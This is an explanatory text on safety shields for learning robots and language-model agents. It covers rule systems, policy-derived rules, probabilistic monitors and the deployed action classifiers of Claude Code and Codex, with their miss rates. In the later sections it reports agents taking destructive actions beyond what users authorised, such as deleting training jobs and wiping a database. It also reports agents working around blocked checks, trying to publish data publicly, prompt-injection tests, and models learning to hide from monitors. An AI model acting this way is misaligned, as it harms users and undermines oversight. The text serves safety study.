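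An action has to be safe in every state the robot might be in. There may be no such action, even when each state has a safe action of its own. Imagine two rooms that look the same, with a fire spreading from behind the robot. In one room the exit is on the left and a pit is on the right, and in the other they are swapped. The robot can escape if it knows which room it is in, but otherwise it has no choice that is sure to be safe. The shield has to keep the robot out of such situations, or make it find out which room it is in while there is still time to escape.

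In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot, and can use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent then scanned, which shortened the list of possible states.

The shield needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that do. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur, because the agent might otherwise rely on a route that does not exist.

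A model with n states can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 different lists of possible states, so in the worst case the calculation time grows exponentially with the size of the model. For the six small grid worlds in the study, the calculation took at most a few minutes. A task with 270 states took 6 seconds, and one with 331 states took 19 seconds.

Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the list of possible states. These agents learned faster than agents with only their own observations but, unlike the shielded agents, still made unsafe choices. The list describes where the agent might be now, and the shield also computes where each action could lead.

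The shield barely improved learning in the task with the faster robot, where an agent moving at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield mostly prevented collisions that were already very unlikely.

### Several learners in one world

A shield's model can become wrong when other learners improve. Suppose a shield estimates the risk at a junction from how often other robots have turned left there. If those robots learn a new route, the shield's probabilities will be out of date, even though the building and the rules have not changed.

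A worst-case model, like the one that treated the second delivery drone as an opponent, avoids this problem. But if every robot treats every other robot as an opponent, two robots at opposite ends of a narrow corridor may both stay out of it.

A joint shield can coordinate the robots by checking all their actions together, so it might let one through while another waits. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With five actions each, four robots have 625 joint actions and ten robots have almost ten million. A filter for continuous actions, such as Gadipudi and colleagues' joint filter, doesn't have to list the combinations, but it still needs information from every robot.

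Separate shields can also rely on each other's guarantees. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car takes half a second to react before it brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 10 metres while reacting and 40 while braking, so if the front car might stop instantly, the rear car has to stay 50 metres behind. If the front car's shield guarantees that it never brakes harder than 5 m/s², both cars need the same braking distance, and a gap of 10 metres is enough. The rear car's shield doesn't need to predict what the front car will learn, because the limit holds for every policy. But the shorter gap is safe only if nothing else can slow the front car more sharply. If the front car hits an obstacle and stops dead, the rear car will hit it.

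## Checking the actions of language-model agents (from 2023)

On its own, a language model only produces text. Since 2023, developers have increasingly connected models to tools that run commands, change files, send messages or make payments. The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next call, and repeats this until the task is finished. A model that works in this way is called a language-model agent. Its actions are tool calls, and a shield can check each one before the software carries it out.

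### Why the earlier shields do not carry over

The water tank's shield needed 602 states, but nobody can list the states for an agent with access to a company's computers, because each state includes every file, every running program and the whole conversation with the user. Nobody has a complete model of what each command might do, either. Failure also has no fixed definition, because it depends on what the user wants. Deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for it but may be a disaster if the user meant a different one.

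A harmful plan can also consist of individually harmless steps. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing, and uploading a file to a website is routine, but an agent that does one after the other may have published the passwords. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a parcel from the porch. Both tasks are reasonable, but the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

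Unlike cars and drones, language-model agents can usually wait while an action is checked. The model already takes seconds to write a tool call, so a check can take seconds too, which is long enough to consult a second model or sometimes a person.

### Written rules

The simplest check is a list of rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son, but the user may also know other Bobs, such as a new colleague. The trigger is any call to the transfer tool, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for approval. The agent can therefore pay the son at once but needs approval to pay the colleague.

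A rule can also stop the task, run a different action the designer chose in advance, or report the violation to the model so it can try something else. Such rules resemble an edit automaton, which can suppress events and insert others. The rule's condition is a short piece of code, so someone has to supply the list of family members and keep it up to date.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot that received ten types of dangerous instruction, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of these instructions, depending on the type. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds, while an average run took about ten seconds.

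The researchers also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the 89 that passed did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

These are good results, but the researchers had written the rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks. The tests therefore measure how well rules work when the designer already knows the dangers. Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules for the household robot. About 96% of what these rules blocked was dangerous, but they blocked only 71% of the dangerous cases. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering plants. Another missed the danger of putting a kettle full of wine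 on a hot stove.

### Rules taken from policy documents

Many organisations have written policies on what their staff and software may do, but no program can check actions against these documents directly. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) converts such documents into rules.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, extracts the individual policies and turns each into a logical rule about statements that are either true or false.
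2. The same model splits vague rules into specific ones and merges duplicates. Human experts can correct the result.
3. The system groups the rules by action, so that it has to check only a few for each call.
4. It learns from labelled examples how much weight each rule should have.

Suppose a bank's policy says that a payment to a new recipient needs the customer's confirmation. When the agent proposes paying Bob, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about payments. It searches the record of the run for whether Bob is a new recipient and whether the customer has confirmed, then checks whether the payment follows the rule.

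Because the extracted rules may contain mistakes, ShieldAgent does not treat them as absolute. It compares the case in which the agent acts with the case in which it does not. Each case scores e^w, where w is the total weight of the rules it obeys, and the system scales the two scores so that they add up to one. It allows the action if

P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε,

where the user chooses ε. Suppose the bank's rule has a weight of 2 and ε is −0.1. Paying a new Bob without confirmation breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1, while not paying obeys it and scores e² = 7.4. The probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference of −0.76 is below the limit, so the system blocks the payment. If the customer has confirmed, both cases obey the rule, the difference is zero and the payment goes ahead. If the rule had a weight of only 0.1, the difference without confirmation would be −0.05, and the system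 would let the payment through.

The researchers tested this on recorded runs of a web agent that they had attacked to make it break policies. The runs covered six environments, including an online shop and GitLab, a site for sharing program code. ShieldAgent classified 90% to 92% of the runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of the safe ones. When GPT-4o was given the complete policy and asked for a verdict, it classified 73% to 76% correctly. ShieldAgent was slower, taking 31 to 34 seconds per run compared with 6 or 7 for GPT-4o.

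Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent check an agent's work at each step and send the agent feedback. Among the GitLab tasks that the agent completed, the share that complied with the policies rose from 23% to 51%, but about half still broke a policy.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

AgentSpec and ShieldAgent check a call when the agent proposes it. In the stove example, a warning is more useful before the robot leaves the kitchen. Wang and Wei's ProbGuard, first released as Pro2Guard, estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later in the run.

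The designer chooses a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often the agent went from one state to another in past runs. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices, since the agent's usual behavior is already part of the probabilities. From the chain, the system calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. ProbGuard therefore calculates the risk if the agent carries on as it usually does, whereas the probabilistic shields of 2018 calculated the lowest risk the agent could still achieve.

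For the transfer to Bob, one state might be "recipient chosen but not verified". Suppose the agent reached this state 20 times in the recordings, verified the recipient 17 times and paid the wrong person 3 times. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition the designer considers possible, so that a danger missing from the recordings does not get zero probability. The estimated risk is then (3 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 18%. If payments to verified recipients are always correct, the run has an 82% chance of staying safe. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would therefore intervene before the agent wrote the transfer call.

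ProbGuard can respond by stopping the run or by adding a warning to the model's instructions. When it only warns, it is a monitor rather than a shield. Wang and Wei compared the two responses on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
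| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning at 0.9 was safer and more productive than stopping at 0.5, because the model often found another way to do the task. Stopping at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the work. The delay stayed below 50 milliseconds per decision because the system can calculate the probability for each state in advance.

Wang and Wei measured how early the monitor gave warnings in a different test, with driving software that contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a violation, the monitor gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead with a threshold of 0.3, and it raised no false alarms in safe scenarios. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. The 0.01-second warning would have been useless, because the calculation takes about a tenth of a second. With a threshold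 of 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

The probabilities are rough because Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs for each household task. By their own analysis, they needed at least 530 to be 95% confident that an estimate is within ten percentage points of the true value. That analysis also assumes that the chosen features capture everything that matters.

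### A second model that judges each call

A developer can have another language model judge each call instead of writing rules for every situation. The two best-documented systems of this kind protect users of the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the user's approval. File reads and searches skip it because they cannot change anything, and edits inside the project skip it because the user can review and undo them. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no to whether the call should be blocked, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, the same model reconsiders the call, reasoning at length before it decides.

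The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action. It removes the results because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker has planted to take control of the agent, a technique called prompt injection. A separate program scans the results for such instructions before the agent receives them.

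Leaving this information out can make this kind of classifier block legitimate actions. If an agent proposed a transfer to Bob, the classifier would receive the user's request and an account number but not the contact list. It might block the transfer because it could not check whether the number was Bob's or invented. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared computer cluster. The classifier's rules forbid this because the job may belong to someone else.

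OpenAI chose differently for Codex. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the results of earlier tool calls as well as the messages, and can look up missing information itself. It could therefore check Bob's account number against the contact list, but text that an attacker had planted in the list could also mislead it.

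Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the reviewer's workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, which restricts actions without judging intentions, and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so harm there can go unnoticed.

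### Asking the user

The oldest method is to show the call to the user and wait for approval. This should work well for the transfer to Bob, since the user can recognise the right account better than any classifier. But people who receive many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

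Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

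People may be more careful with their own files than with a test environment, so the true rate could be higher, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring human approval as well as the classifier's for every command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What the deployed systems miss

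In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 and uses it for its own agents, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Both companies have published error rates. In the table, an action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user authorised.

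| System | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 commands from the study with testers | 11% |
| Codex | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections aimed at running code or leaking data | 0.7% |

Each company built its own tests, so the rows do not show which system is better. The first row is the most realistic, but it covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

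False alarms are rare. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, but it would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, fewer than the full classifier missed. Most of the full classifier's blocks are probably still mistakes, because dangerous calls are even rarer than false alarms in ordinary work. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, because users approve requests readily.

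Outside testers have found weaknesses too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without such protection, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of the attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 5.8% with it. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

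Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Sessions were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes in about two thousand containers (isolated groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, and they were blocked.

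Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. A person watching the screen could hardly have reacted in time. A rule requiring approval before any command deletes a database would have prevented the loss, if the rule had recognised the command and the user had read the prompt. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to working systems.

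### Reacting to a refusal and training on it

When a shield refuses a call, the refusal is added to the text from which the model writes its next call, so the agent can change its behaviour within the same task without retraining. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received. False alarms therefore do much less harm, since a wrongly blocked call usually leads to one more attempt rather than a failed task.

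But the agent may also look for a way around the refusal. In one case from Anthropic's log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but auto mode blocked that attempt.

Repeated attempts also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous calls, and its mistakes on different versions of a call are independent, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The mistakes are probably not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why an agent's attempts should be limited. Claude Code and Codex both return the reason for a refusal with an instruction not to work around it. Claude Code goes back to asking the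 user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Codex ends its current turn after three in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

A monitor's refusal normally affects the model only until the conversation ends. The effect can last longer if the developer later trains the model on records that include the monitor's verdicts, for example by rewarding runs with fewer refusals. Models can learn to hide what a monitor looks for, so a fall in refusals after such training could mean either that the model proposes fewer dangerous actions or that the monitor recognises fewer of them. The developer would need a separate test to find out which.

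Like the learned monitors for robots, ProbGuard can become outdated after any further training of the agent, even if the training does not use ProbGuard's verdicts. The designer would then have to record new runs and refit the Markov chain, because ProbGuard does not update it while the agent is running. AgentSpec's rule about transfers would still apply unchanged, because it depends only on who receives the money.
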